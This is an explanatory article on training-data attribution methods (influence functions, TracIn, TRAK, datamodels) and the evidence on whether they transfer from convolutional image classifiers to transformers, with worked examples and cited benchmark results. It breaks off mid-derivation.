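# Do training-data attribution methods built for convolutional image classifiers work on transformers and multimodal models?

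## What training-data attribution measures

Training-data attribution estimates how much each example in a model's training set affected a particular output of that model. The output, which researchers call the query, might be a classifier's label for a photograph, a sentence from a language model or a generated picture. Training-data attribution differs from input attribution, which scores the pixels or words of the input rather than the training examples.

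Researchers first tested many of these methods on small convolutional image classifiers, where they could check an estimate by deleting data and retraining. The models people now most want to examine are transformers trained on huge collections of text, and multimodal models that combine text with images. Retraining these models repeatedly usually takes too much compute, so users often have to assume that a method that worked on a small image classifier still works on a much larger model with a different design.

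The assumption matters because people act on the scores. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) lists data governance, auditing, pricing and debugging among the uses of attribution. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) gives an example of successful debugging. Koh and Liang trained a model on records of 20,000 diabetic patients to predict which ones a hospital would readmit. The full data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted. Koh and Liang deliberately removed 20 of the other 21, and the resulting model misjudged many children in the test set. The cause was not apparent from the model's coefficients, because 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one marking a patient as a child, but attribution identified it. For a misjudged child, the four children left in the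 training set scored 30 to 40 times as high as the next most influential patient.

Auditors can use the same kind of score to find the documents behind a biased output. Using scores to assign credit is more contentious. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes work that traces generated music to copyrighted recordings, and schemes that would pay contributors in proportion to their scores, where inaccurate scores would send money to the wrong people.

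### The models and how they learn

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A loss measures how far the network's output on one example is from the desired output, and training adjusts the parameters to make the average loss small. The gradient of the loss gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss changes as that parameter increases. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest training procedure, repeatedly computes the gradient on a small batch of examples and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction.

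Convolutional networks apply the same small filters at every position of an image and combine the local patterns they detect into larger ones. Transformers split their input into pieces, such as fragments of words or patches of an image, and combine information from all the pieces using weights that depend on the content. Developers commonly pretrain a large transformer in a long run on a very large corpus, then fine-tune it in a shorter run on a smaller, targeted dataset.

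### The leave-one-out effect and the influence function

Suppose a training set has n examples, and training on all of them gives parameters θ. Remove one example z, train again, and call the new parameters θ′. For a query q with loss L, the leave-one-out effect of z is

L(q, θ′) − L(q, θ).

A positive value means the query's loss went up without z, so z had been helping. Measuring this for every example takes n extra training runs. Koh and Liang therefore used the influence function, which statisticians developed in the 1970s and 1980s, to estimate these values without retraining.

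The derivation replaces deletion with a small change of weight. Write R(θ) for the average training loss, and let θ(ε) be the parameters that minimise R(θ) + ε L(z, θ). Setting ε to 0 gives back the original model, and setting it to −1/n deletes z exactly. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

∇R(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.

Now let Δ be the shift from θ(0) to θ(ε), and expand this equation around θ(0). The term ∇R(θ(0)) vanishes, because the original training run also ended at a minimum. Keeping only first-order terms leaves

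H Δ + ε ∇L(z) ≈ 0, and so Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R, which describes its curvature. Putting in ε = −1/n gives the parameter shift from deleting z. Multiplying that shift by the query's gradient turns it into a change in the query's loss:

leave-one-out effect ≈ (1/n) ∇L(q) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Koh and Liang report the effect of adding weight to z, which has the opposite sign. Sign conventions differ between papers, so a reader comparing results has to check which one each paper uses.

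The training gradient ∇L(z) measures how strongly z pulls on the parameters. If the model already fits z almost perfectly, both this gradient and the score are close to zero. The query gradient ∇L(q) identifies the parameters to which the query is sensitive. The inverse Hessian accounts for how strongly the rest of the training set constrains the parameters. The same pull moves the parameters only a little in directions that many examples constrain, where curvature is high, and much further in directions that few examples constrain.

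Koh and Liang tried leaving factors out of the influence formula for a simple classifier that separated handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the inverse Hessian, the formula rated every training image with the query's label as helpful and every image of the other digit as harmful, even though many of the images that were actually harmful shared the query's label.

A one-parameter model is small enough to check by hand. This one predicts y as θx, with loss ½(θx − y)², and is trained on the four examples below. The best slope is θ = 2, and the curvature is the average of x², which is 2.5. The query is a new point with x = 1 and true value 0, so its loss and gradient are both 2. For training example B, the formula gives ¼ × 2 × (1/2.5) × (−2) = −0.40.

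| Training example | x | y | Gradient at θ = 2 | Predicted change in query loss on removal | Actual change after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.20 | +0.23 |
| B | 1 | 4 | −2 | −0.40 | −0.42 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 2 | +0.40 | +0.72 |
| D | 2 | 4.5 | −1 | −0.20 | −0.32 |

All four estimates have the correct sign and are in the correct order. The estimates for A and B are close to the true effects, but the estimate for C is little more than half the true effect. The formula holds the curvature fixed, but C contributes 40% of it, so removing C changes the model more than the formula predicts. A single example rarely contributes such a large share in a training set of many thousands.

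The derivation rests on three assumptions:

- The training loss is a sum with one term per example. Otherwise there is no separate term to down-weight.
- Training has reached a minimum. Otherwise ∇R(θ(0)) does not drop out.
- The Hessian is invertible, with positive curvature in every direction. In a flat direction the formula divides by zero.

The loss also has to be smooth enough to have second derivatives. Logistic regression, a simple classifier whose loss has a single minimum, meets all these conditions. Koh and Liang tested it on classifying images of the ten digits, using 55,000 images, and found that predicted and actual changes matched closely.

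*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that neural networks usually break the last two assumptions on the list. Developers rarely train the networks to a minimum, and the networks' loss surfaces have flat and downward-curving directions. The standard fix is damping, which adds a constant to the curvature in every direction so that the inverse exists. This penalizes moving the parameters far. Deng and colleagues warn in their survey that the accuracy of the scores depends on the size of the constant, which is hard to choose without a ground truth to tune against. With damping, the formula also no longer estimates quite the leave-one-out effect.

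A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, so nobody computes it in full. Practical methods approximate its inverse instead. EK-FAC, for example, does this layer by layer.

### Gradient similarity and TracIn

Comparing gradients directly avoids the Hessian and takes the least computation. The best-known method of this kind is TracIn, which Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*. An SGD step on example z with step size η changes the parameters by −η ∇L(z). To first order, this lowers the loss on a query q by η ∇L(q) · ∇L(z), so the loss falls if the two gradients point the same way and rises if they point in opposite directions. TracIn adds up these products over every step that used z to get the influence of z on q.

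Following every step of a long run is impractical, so the usable version relies on k saved copies of the parameters, called checkpoints:

TracIn(z, q) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇L(z, θᵢ) · ∇L(q, θᵢ), summed over checkpoints i = 1 to k.

With one checkpoint, this is gradient similarity. Garima and colleagues tested the first-order step on a small digit classifier and found a correlation of 0.978 between the predicted and actual changes in loss at each update. But the formula assumes SGD, and they note that the derivation has to change for other optimisers such as Adam, which rescales each parameter's step. Developers train most transformers with a variant of Adam.

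Dropping the curvature can reverse the ranking of two training examples. If a model has two parameters, with curvatures 4 and 0.5, and a query has gradient (1, 1), then a training example with gradient (2, 0) gets a similarity of 2 and one with gradient (0, 1) gets 1. Dividing each parameter's contribution by its curvature changes the scores to 0.5 and 2. This could not happen with a single parameter, because the curvature would rescale every score by the same factor.

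TracIn also has a different target from the influence function. It keeps the training set fixed and divides the change in the query's loss during training among the training examples. In the idealised version, with one example per step, the scores add up exactly to the total fall in that loss over the run. Garima and colleagues consider this the better target when a training set contains copies or near copies. If one of two identical examples is deleted, the model can still learn the same thing from the other, so the leave-one-out effect of each may be close to zero even though the pair mattered a good deal. This is a problem for assigning credit, but an engineer deciding whether to delete one file would want to know that the deletion will make little or no difference.

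### Three kinds of ground truth

Researchers test an attribution method by comparing its scores with independent measurements. They have used at least three kinds, each involving a different change to training.

The leave-one-out effect is the most direct measure. It has a single value in a linear model, but in a neural network it varies somewhat between training runs because the starting parameters and the order of the data are random. Researchers usually average over many runs to address this. Even so, Deng and colleagues report in their survey that models trained with and without a single example are often indistinguishable on modern datasets. A method can then score badly because there was almost no effect to predict. Researchers usually report the Pearson correlation between predicted and measured changes across training examples.

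A second approach holds the randomness fixed. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) replay one training run with the same starting point and batches, but leave z out of the update at a single step. The ground truth is the difference this makes to the query's loss at the end of the run. They call this the trajectory-specific leave-one-out effect, or more plainly, single-step removal. A method estimates the effect by tracking the small disturbance through all the later steps.

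Single-step removal and ordinary leave-one-out can give very different results, both correct, as the four-example model shows. Suppose gradient descent trains the model on all four examples at every step, with a step size of 0.1, except that B is left out of one step. Each later step multiplies the resulting change in the slope by 1 − 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.75. After twenty later steps, about 0.3% of the change remains, and the slope is almost back at 2. B's single-step effect is then close to zero, while its leave-one-out effect is still −0.42. A neural network may never return to the same parameters after such a change, so the timing of an example can itself matter.

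The most widely used measurement today is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) proposed in *TRAK*. It tests how well an attribution method predicts the effects of large changes to the training set. The evaluator draws many random, equal-sized subsets of the training data, trains a fresh model on each and records the model's output for a query, such as its loss. The attribution method predicts each output by summing its scores for the examples in that subset. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between the predicted and recorded outputs, averaged over many queries. A score of 1 means the method ranked the subsets perfectly, and 0 means the two rankings were uncorrelated. Park and colleagues say that 100 to 500 trained models are enough for an estimate.

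*Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) gives the current formal definition, which uses the expected output over training randomness. Training only a few models per subset adds some noise to the estimate of that expectation, which pulls the score towards zero.

The four-example model illustrates the calculation. Each score now represents the effect of including an example, so the predicted changes in the earlier table switch sign: A gets −0.2, B +0.4, C −0.4 and D +0.2. Here are four two-example subsets, with the model refitted on each.

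| Training subset | Sum of scores | Slope after refitting | Query loss after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and D | +0.6 | 2.60 | 3.38 |
| A and B | +0.2 | 2.50 | 3.13 |
| C and D | −0.2 | 1.88 | 1.76 |
| A and C | −0.6 | 1.40 | 0.98 |

The two orders agree, so the LDS for this query is 1. The sums are far from the actual losses, but this doesn't affect the LDS, which compares only the order. A worse method might swap the scores of A and D. Its sums, from the top row down, would be +0.2, +0.6, −0.6 and −0.2. Every subset would then be one place out of position, and the LDS would drop to 0.6.

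A correlation of 0.6 on one of these measurements cannot be compared directly with a correlation of 0.6 on another. The leave-one-out test and single-step removal rank individual examples, whose effects may be tiny. The LDS ranks subsets that differ substantially, so the effects are larger and errors in individual scores can cancel out.

The choice of test can determine whether a method appears to work well or not at all. Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) evaluated several methods on more than one test using *dattri*, a software library for attribution. On linear models, TRAK, which treats a network as if it were linear in its parameters, did much better than chance on both leave-one-out correlation and the LDS. On neural networks, it still did much better than chance on the LDS, but not on leave-one-out correlation, where it did no better than chance. If one research group reported TRAK's LDS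 for a convolutional network and another reported its leave-one-out correlation for a transformer, readers could not infer anything about architecture from the gap.

### What it would mean for a method to carry over

The claim that a method "works on transformers" can mean four different things.

In the weakest sense, an attribution method works on a new architecture if it runs. Garima and colleagues describe TracIn as applicable to any model trained with SGD or a variant of it, whatever its architecture. They are right in this sense, because any network trained with gradients has gradients to compare. Running the method at large scale takes substantial engineering, but producing a score for every training example is not evidence that the scores are correct.

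A stronger claim is that the method predicts the results of retraining. Evidence for this must come from one of the ground truths above, measured on the new kind of model. This claim is the closest to the definition of attribution, and testing it takes more compute as models grow.

Many users instead want the method to find relevant examples, such as documents that state a fact the model has just repeated. This is a different goal from predicting retraining, and the two can favour different examples. Koh and Liang retrained only the top layer of a pretrained image network to tell dogs from fish, then looked for the training images that most helped it recognise a particular fish. Some of them were photographs of dogs. Such a photograph can shift the boundary between the two classes in the fish's favour, but a person judging by relevance would mark it as a mistake because it looks nothing like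 the fish. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) argues that close agreement with retraining does not guarantee better retrieval, partly because the retraining targets are noisy.

Finally, a method may help in an application. Koh and Liang flipped a random 10% of the labels in a set of emails marked as spam or not spam, then used each email's influence on its own loss to decide which ones a person should check first. This repaired the data faster than checking at random or starting with the emails that had the highest loss. Park and colleagues caution that such tests may depend too much on the details of the task to support comparisons between settings. A method can also succeed at the task without accurately predicting the effects of retraining. In the *dattri* tests on neural networks, TracIn did better than chance at finding mislabelled examples but no better than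 chance at predicting leave-one-out effects.

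## Convolutional image classifiers: the original evidence

### The first retraining checks

The first evidence that influence functions work on neural networks came from one very small convolutional network. Koh and Liang trained it in 2017 on a tenth of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and gave it only 2,616 parameters because they needed to retrain it many times. They picked a test image that the network misclassified, scored the training images by their influence on it, and removed the 100 most influential, one at a time. The Pearson correlation between the predicted and measured changes in loss was 0.86.

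The theory did not guarantee a result this good, because the network had still not converged after 500,000 steps and its curvature was not positive in every direction, which made damping necessary. But the procedure also favoured the formula. Each retraining run started from the trained parameters and continued for 30,000 steps without the removed image, which kept the new network close to the old one, where a first-order estimate works best. The experiment also covered only the images with the largest predicted effects, which are the easiest to distinguish from noise.

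Koh and Liang also tested influence on their dog-and-fish classifier, which was built on a much larger network. They used it to work out how to alter a training image, with changes too small for a person to see, so that the retrained model would misclassify a chosen test image. For 335 of the 591 test images that the model had originally classified correctly, altering one of the 1,800 training images was enough to cause the error. Altering ten was enough for all but one. But they retrained only the top layer, which amounts to logistic regression on fixed features, so the attack tested the formula in a setting that largely meets its assumptions.

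### The dispute over deeper networks

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, found that the MNIST result mostly did not hold for larger networks. They started with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, because networks for it are small enough to compute the exact Hessian. With one hidden layer of five units, the Spearman correlation between estimates and retraining was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and deeper networks also did worse. Because the Hessian was exact, a poor approximation of it could not have caused the low correlations.

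Basu and colleagues then studied standard convolutional networks, using MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The networks are listed below roughly from shallowest to deepest, and all had weight decay. For each network, they took the test image with the highest loss and another with the median loss.

| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
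|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

*Spearman correlation between influence estimates and retraining*

Each correlation in the table comes from one test image and 40 training images. With so few, two unrelated rankings would give a correlation beyond ±0.31 about one time in twenty, so small differences in the table mean little. Still, ResNet-50 ranks at or near the bottom of every column. The effect of weight decay was less consistent. For the highest-loss image on CIFAR-10, removing weight decay raised ResNet-18's correlation from 0.42 to 0.69, whereas on Iris removing it lowered the correlation.

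On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images that Basu and colleagues tried. But the ground truth was unreliable here too. When they trained the original model for two more passes through the data, with nothing removed, the loss on one of the two test images changed by 0.68. Removing one photograph would probably have a much smaller effect. The ImageNet result is therefore weak evidence against influence functions, and Basu and colleagues suggested removing groups of examples instead of single ones.

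Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size and found no statistically significant effect of width or depth. They attributed the earlier finding to too little repetition. But their test may have been insensitive to depth, because they retrained only the top layer and computed influence only for its parameters. With the lower layers fixed, the problem is close to logistic regression regardless of how many lower layers there are. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they too found that the correlation fell sharply as networks grew.

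Epifano and colleagues mainly blamed the way researchers had checked the estimates. When they removed an image and continued training an MNIST network, the query's loss fluctuated, which suggested that the network had left its original minimum. They also showed two cases with a Spearman correlation of about 0.85, one in which the predicted changes matched the actual changes apart from scale and one in which they deviated widely. They concluded that such tests could not show that influence functions are inaccurate. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't show that the estimates for large networks were accurate.

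### What influence functions track instead

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, explained much of the disagreement. They divided the difference between an influence estimate and leave-one-out retraining into five parts:

- The formula describes a small move away from the trained parameters, but a network retrained from scratch may end up at a different minimum (the warm-start gap).
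- Damping penalises movement away from the trained parameters, and ordinary retraining has no such penalty (the proximity gap).
- If the original training stopped early, retraining to a minimum mixes the effect of removing an example with the effect of training for longer (the non-convergence gap).
- The formula keeps only first-order terms (linearisation error).
- Practical methods only approximate the product of the inverse Hessian and a gradient (solver error).

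Across fully connected and convolutional networks, Bae and colleagues found that the first three parts were much larger than the last two. They therefore defined a new target that leaves out the first three, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). If training stopped at parameters θₛ, the PBRF for removing example z is the θ that minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ D(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θₛ, xᵢ)) − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θₛ‖².

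Here f(θ, xᵢ) is the model's output on training input xᵢ, and D is the Bregman divergence, which measures how far that output has moved from the original. If ℓ is the loss as a function of the output y, then D(y, yₛ) = ℓ(y) − ℓ(yₛ) − ∇ℓ(yₛ) · (y − yₛ). For the loss ½(y − t)², this is ½(y − yₛ)². The middle term rewards a higher loss on z, which cancels z's contribution to training, and the last term is the damping. So the PBRF describes a model that has unlearned z while changing its other predictions and its parameters as little as possible.

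The four-example model from the previous section shows why this matters when training stops early. Suppose training stopped at a slope of 1.5, before reaching 2. Removing B and retraining to the minimum moves the slope up to 1.78, and the query's loss rises by 0.46. B had been pulling the slope up, and the loss rises only because the model finishes its training, but the rise could easily be misread as a sign that B had been helping. The PBRF without damping puts the slope at 1.22, which lowers the query's loss by 0.38, the same fall that the influence function gives when evaluated at 1.5.

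In neural networks, influence estimates also matched the PBRF more closely than they matched retraining from scratch. Bae and colleagues deleted 20 random MNIST training images, one at a time, and compared the estimates with both. For ResNet-20, the deepest network in this comparison, the Pearson correlation was 0.09 with retraining and 0.81 with the PBRF. For the four other networks, the correlations ranged from −0.55 to 0.45 with retraining and from 0.93 to 0.99 with the PBRF. Rank correlations with the PBRF varied more, and LeNet's was only 0.52. In separate tests on a fully connected network, they found no strong relationship between depth and the size of the gaps.

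They also measured the gaps for a two-layer transformer trained on text. The first three gaps again dominated, and non-convergence was the largest. This suggests that the reinterpretation isn't specific to convolutional networks, although they reported no correlations for the transformer.

One could object that the PBRF was chosen as a target because the method approximates it well. It doesn't measure what would happen if a developer deleted a file and retrained from scratch. Bae and colleagues reply that many uses, such as finding mislabelled examples, don't require knowing that. The PBRF also has a definite value for a given trained model, so researchers can use it to check whether an approximation of the curvature that takes less computation has made the scores worse.

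### Datamodels

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, took a more direct approach and learned the scores from retraining. They trained networks on many random subsets of CIFAR-10, each typically containing half of the images, and recorded how confidently each network classified a given query. They then fitted a linear regression to predict this output from which training images were in the subset. The regression has one coefficient per training image, which is that image's attribution score. A penalty sets most coefficients to zero, on the assumption that each query depends on relatively few images.

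The approach assumes nothing about gradients, curvature or convergence, but it does assume that the effects of training images roughly add up, which was far from obvious for a neural network. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained 100 networks on each of several new subsets and compared their average output with the regression's predictions. The two agreed almost perfectly. Some of that agreement could have come from certain images being easier than others, because the comparison pooled many queries. But they also found a strong linear relationship for individual images.

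The drawback of datamodels is that they require many trained networks. Park and colleagues fitted them using as many as 300,000 CIFAR-10 networks to provide a benchmark for their own method.

### How TRAK works

Park and colleagues designed TRAK in 2023 to approach the accuracy of datamodels while training far fewer networks. It approximates the neural network as a logistic regression, for which statisticians have had a good leave-one-out formula since 1981.

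The first step is to choose which output to attribute. For a classifier that gives probability p to the correct class, TRAK uses

f = log(p / (1 − p)).

Rearranging this gives p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ), so the usual classification loss, −log p, becomes log(1 + e⁻ᶠ). This is the loss of a two-class logistic regression, where the classes are "correct" and "incorrect" however many classes the original problem had. The output f is also closer to a linear function of the training set than the loss is, which suits a method that adds up scores.

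TRAK then treats f as linear in the parameters near their trained values θ*:

f(z, θ) ≈ f(z, θ*) + ∇f(z, θ*) · (θ − θ*).

Within this approximation, the network is a logistic regression whose input for each image is the gradient ∇f instead of the pixels.

A gradient has as many entries as the network has parameters, so TRAK next multiplies it by a random matrix to get a much shorter vector φ. Such projections approximately preserve the inner products between gradients, which the scores depend on. Park and colleagues used 20,000 dimensions for CIFAR-10 and 15,000 for ImageNet.

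The leave-one-out formula can now give a score for training example z and query q:

score(z, q) = φ(q) · (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(z) × (1 − p_z),

where Φ is the matrix of projected gradients for the whole training set, and p_z is the probability the model gives to the correct class of z. This is close to the influence function. The matrix ΦᵀΦ stands in for the Hessian, and 1 − p_z converts the gradient of f into the gradient of the loss, apart from its sign. A training image that the model classifies with 99% confidence therefore gets a tenth of the weight of one it classifies with 90% confidence, if everything else is equal. Park and colleagues dropped two other terms from the classical formula because they did not improve the results.

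Finally, TRAK averages over several networks, each trained on a different random subset of the data, to reduce the effect of chance differences between training runs. It averages the 1 − p_z factors separately from the rest of the formula and multiplies the two averages. On problems with many classes, it also shrinks all scores towards zero and sets the smallest to exactly zero.

Park and colleagues tested how much each part of TRAK contributes to its LDS on the cats and dogs in CIFAR-10. The standard version scored 0.499. Leaving out the 1 − p_z term lowered this to 0.391, and leaving out the inverse matrix lowered it to 0.056. Without that matrix, TRAK is little more than gradient similarity, so the correction for curvature accounted for most of its success. Averaging over networks mattered nearly as much, since a single network scored 0.096 in a similar test.

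### TRAK's scores and cost in 2023

Park and colleagues measured the LDS by drawing 100 random halves of each training set and training five networks on each half. The table compares TRAK with datamodels at particular compute budgets and gives times for a single A100 GPU.

| Training data | Network | TRAK: LDS | TRAK: networks and time | Datamodels: LDS | Datamodels: networks and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
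| CIFAR-10, cats and dogs only | ResNet-9 | 0.203 | 5 networks, 3 minutes | 0.162 | 1,000 networks, 500 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-9 | 0.271 | 20 networks, 20 minutes | 0.199 | 5,000 networks, 2,500 minutes |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 0.188 | 100 networks, 2,920 minutes | 0.145 | 30,000 networks, 525,000 minutes |

For ImageNet, this is the difference between two days and a year. Datamodels could outperform TRAK, but only with even more networks. With 100 networks, TRAK scored 0.41 on CIFAR-10. These results were strong for 2023 but far from a perfect score of 1, especially on ImageNet.

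Older methods did much worse. TracIn scored 0.056 on CIFAR-10 and influence functions scored 0.037. The comparison is a little unfair to influence functions in general, because Park and colleagues could compute them only for the last layer. With more layers, the calculation diverged or ran out of memory. When they restricted TRAK to the last layer, its score on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.41 to 0.12, even with 100 networks. Much of TRAK's advantage therefore came from using the whole network's gradients.

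### Where TRAK's approximations hold

TRAK had little theory behind it until Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, worked out how much error each of its steps adds. They compared two extreme cases, where the query is a copy of the training example and where the two are unrelated. In both, treating the network as linear produced errors about as large as the influence itself, and the leave-one-out formula added almost no further error.

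With the linear approximation, however, a copy still scored much higher than an unrelated example. So TRAK can often identify the most influential examples, even though its exact values and ranking are unreliable.

Projection can close this gap. If it keeps a fraction r of the dimensions, a copy's score shrinks in proportion to r, but the scores of unrelated examples shrink only in proportion to √r. With one hundredth of the dimensions, a copy's score shrinks by a factor of 100 and an unrelated example's by a factor of 10. Tong and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 200 parameters. They divided the 5th percentile of the copies' scores by the 95th percentile of the unrelated examples' scores. The ratio was 1.66 for the true influence and 1.49 before projection. It fell to 1.11 with half of the dimensions and to 0.42 with a tenth, where many unrelated examples outscored some of the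 copies.

It is unclear how far this applies to the networks people use in practice. The main theorems cover models with fewer parameters than training examples. A standard ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, roughly nine times the number of training images in ImageNet, and TRAK's projection kept only about one dimension in 700. Park and colleagues also found that adding dimensions raised the LDS only up to a point, after which it fell. One likely reason is that when a model has more parameters than examples, ΦᵀΦ is not invertible until projection reduces the dimension of the vectors, so projection also provides some damping. Tong and colleagues report that experiments on CIFAR-10 agreed qualitatively with their theory, but they leave a full treatment of models with more parameters than examples to future work.

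### Reliance on labels, small data and cheap retraining

TRAK's output function and the factor 1 − p_z both rely on class labels, because they need a correct answer to which the model assigns a probability. Park and colleagues show that the derivation extends to other losses that are convex in the chosen output, but extending it requires finding an output that is nearly linear in the training data. They had to construct a new one for CLIP, which matches images with captions. They also used class size to decide how many scores to keep on ImageNet, choosing 1,000 non-zero scores per query because each class has about 1,300 training images.

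Leave-one-out tests need small datasets. Removing one example changes the training loss by one part in 150 on Iris, one in 60,000 on the full MNIST and one in 1.2 million on ImageNet, where the effect was lost in noise. TRAK is easier to test on large datasets because the linear datamodeling score (LDS) removes half of the data at once, but TRAK must still compute a gradient for every training example. On ImageNet, the projected gradients come to about 18 billion numbers for each network that TRAK averages over.

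Datamodels and the LDS depend on fast retraining. At the speeds Park and colleagues report, training the 500 networks behind each LDS would take about four hours on CIFAR-10 and six days on ImageNet. TRAK also averages over several networks, but Park and colleagues found that they could partly replace separate training runs with checkpoints from the same run. On CIFAR-10, 100 checkpoints from five runs gave an LDS of 0.329, compared with 0.355 for 100 separate runs. Influence functions need only one trained model, and the PBRF can be used to check them without retraining from scratch. Even so, for each example they removed, Bae and colleagues trained for half as many passes through the data as in the original run.

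## The same method on small convolutional networks and transformers

A clean test of whether attribution methods transfer between architectures would change only the network. The experiments closest to this gave the same photographs to a ResNet and a vision transformer, which takes image patches as input. Other experiments applied the same formula to small convolutional networks and language models, and their results suggest that the optimiser is a large source of error.

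### A ResNet and a vision transformer on the same images

Li, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, trained a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on the same 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They scored the photographs with TRAK and TracIn, using only the final checkpoint for each, which reduces TracIn to gradient similarity. To measure the LDS, they trained new networks on 100 random halves of the data and used 1,000 other photographs as queries. They also tried a version of each method that learns a weight for each layer's gradients.

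| Method | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18, learned weights | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/16, learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.114 | 0.239 | 0.097 | 0.176 |
| TRAK | 0.169 | 0.233 | 0.148 | 0.167 |

*LDS, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.01 on each score*

Without learned weights, both methods scored about 0.02 lower on the transformer than on the ResNet. The gap between the two methods was larger, about 0.05, and TRAK was ahead on both networks, so a comparison on the ResNet alone would have identified the better method for the transformer too. But the ResNet scores were already low, so the transformer scores could not have been much lower.

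The learned weights made more difference than the change of network. A gradient similarity score is a sum of contributions from every layer, and TracIn counts them equally. Li and colleagues multiply each contribution by a weight. Because the correct scores are unknown, they assume that the training images an existing method ranks highest are mostly the right ones, and choose the weights that make those images stand out most from the rest. They acknowledge that the weights inherit some of the original method's biases, but the higher LDS is still evidence of improvement, because the retrained networks used to measure it were not used to learn the weights. Weighted TracIn roughly matched weighted TRAK on both networks. The transformer gained less from the weights, which widened the gap between the two networks to about 0.06.

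The networks also differed in ways that have little to do with convolution. ViT-B/16 has about 86 million parameters, more than seven times as many as ResNet-18, but Li and colleagues compressed the gradients of both to a similar length (11,264 and 12,800 numbers), so the transformer's gradients probably lost more information. Vision transformers usually need far more than 50,000 images to classify well, so this one was probably less accurate. Developers also tend to train the two types with different optimisers and schedules. If the transformer varied more from one training run to the next, retraining noise would have lowered its LDS even if the attribution was equally accurate.

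A practical test on the same two architectures gave the opposite ranking. Following Koh and Liang's approach to emails, Li and colleagues corrupted 10% of the training labels and ranked images by their influence on their own loss. They measured how often a randomly chosen mislabelled image outranked a correctly labelled one, which would be 50% by chance. TRAK reached 60% on the ResNet and 80% on the transformer, and TracIn reached 54% and 71%. Part of the difference may come from normalisation, since they normalised the scores in whichever way worked best for each network.

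They also trained GPT-2-small, a language model with about 124 million parameters, from scratch on Wikipedia text. TracIn had an LDS of 0.063, TRAK 0.127 and influence functions with EK-FAC 0.151. Learned weights raised these to 0.092, 0.146 and 0.183. TRAK scored higher than TracIn, as it did on images, but comparing the scores with those on images shows little about the effect of architecture, because the data, the task and the amount of training also changed.

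On GPT-2, the best method depended on the test. For each method, Li and colleagues trained the finished model for one more step on the 128 training passages that the method ranked highest for a query, then measured how much more probable the query became. TRAK's passages raised the query's probability most, although EK-FAC had a higher LDS than TRAK.

### Influence maps on a vision transformer

Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, ask which parts of a training image matter for a query. They start from the cosine similarity between the two images' gradients, a version of gradient similarity that ignores the gradients' lengths. They then calculate how sensitive this similarity is to each pixel of the training image. This produces a map of the training image, whereas input attribution maps the query.

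They applied the procedure to a ResNet-18, a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16. All three networks were pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on the same collection of photographs of 20 kinds of object, with the same preprocessing and fine-tuning protocol. This makes the networks more closely matched than in most comparisons of architectures.

The transformer's maps had a visible grid of 16-by-16-pixel squares. Bacha and George trace the grid to the network's first operation, which flattens each patch of that size and turns it into a single vector. The gradient passes back through this operation separately for each patch, and the resulting scores often look uniform within it. Someone inspecting the map can see which patch mattered but may not be able to locate a smaller detail inside it.

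Bacha and George compared the architectures only visually. They did their numerical check on a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. They kept the 20% of a training image's pixels with the highest scores, replaced the others with the dataset's average, and trained for one more step on the result. The query's loss fell by 0.08 on average, whereas it rose by 0.08 when they kept a random 20% instead. So the maps picked out useful pixels on that small network, but for the vision transformer the only evidence is that the method runs and produces plausible pictures.

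### Following an example through training

In 2026, Deng and colleagues examined the optimiser directly. They started with a formula that Satoshi Hara and colleagues derived for SGD in 2019, which estimates the effect of single-step removal.

Suppose one update leaves out example z. Ignoring the division by batch size, the parameters end up η ∇L(z) away from where they would have been, where η is the learning rate, another name for the step size. The next update starts from slightly different parameters, so its gradient is slightly different too. To first order, this multiplies the shift by I − ηH, where H is the curvature at that step and I is the identity matrix. The same thing happens at every later step. If k steps remain, with curvatures H₁ to Hₖ, then

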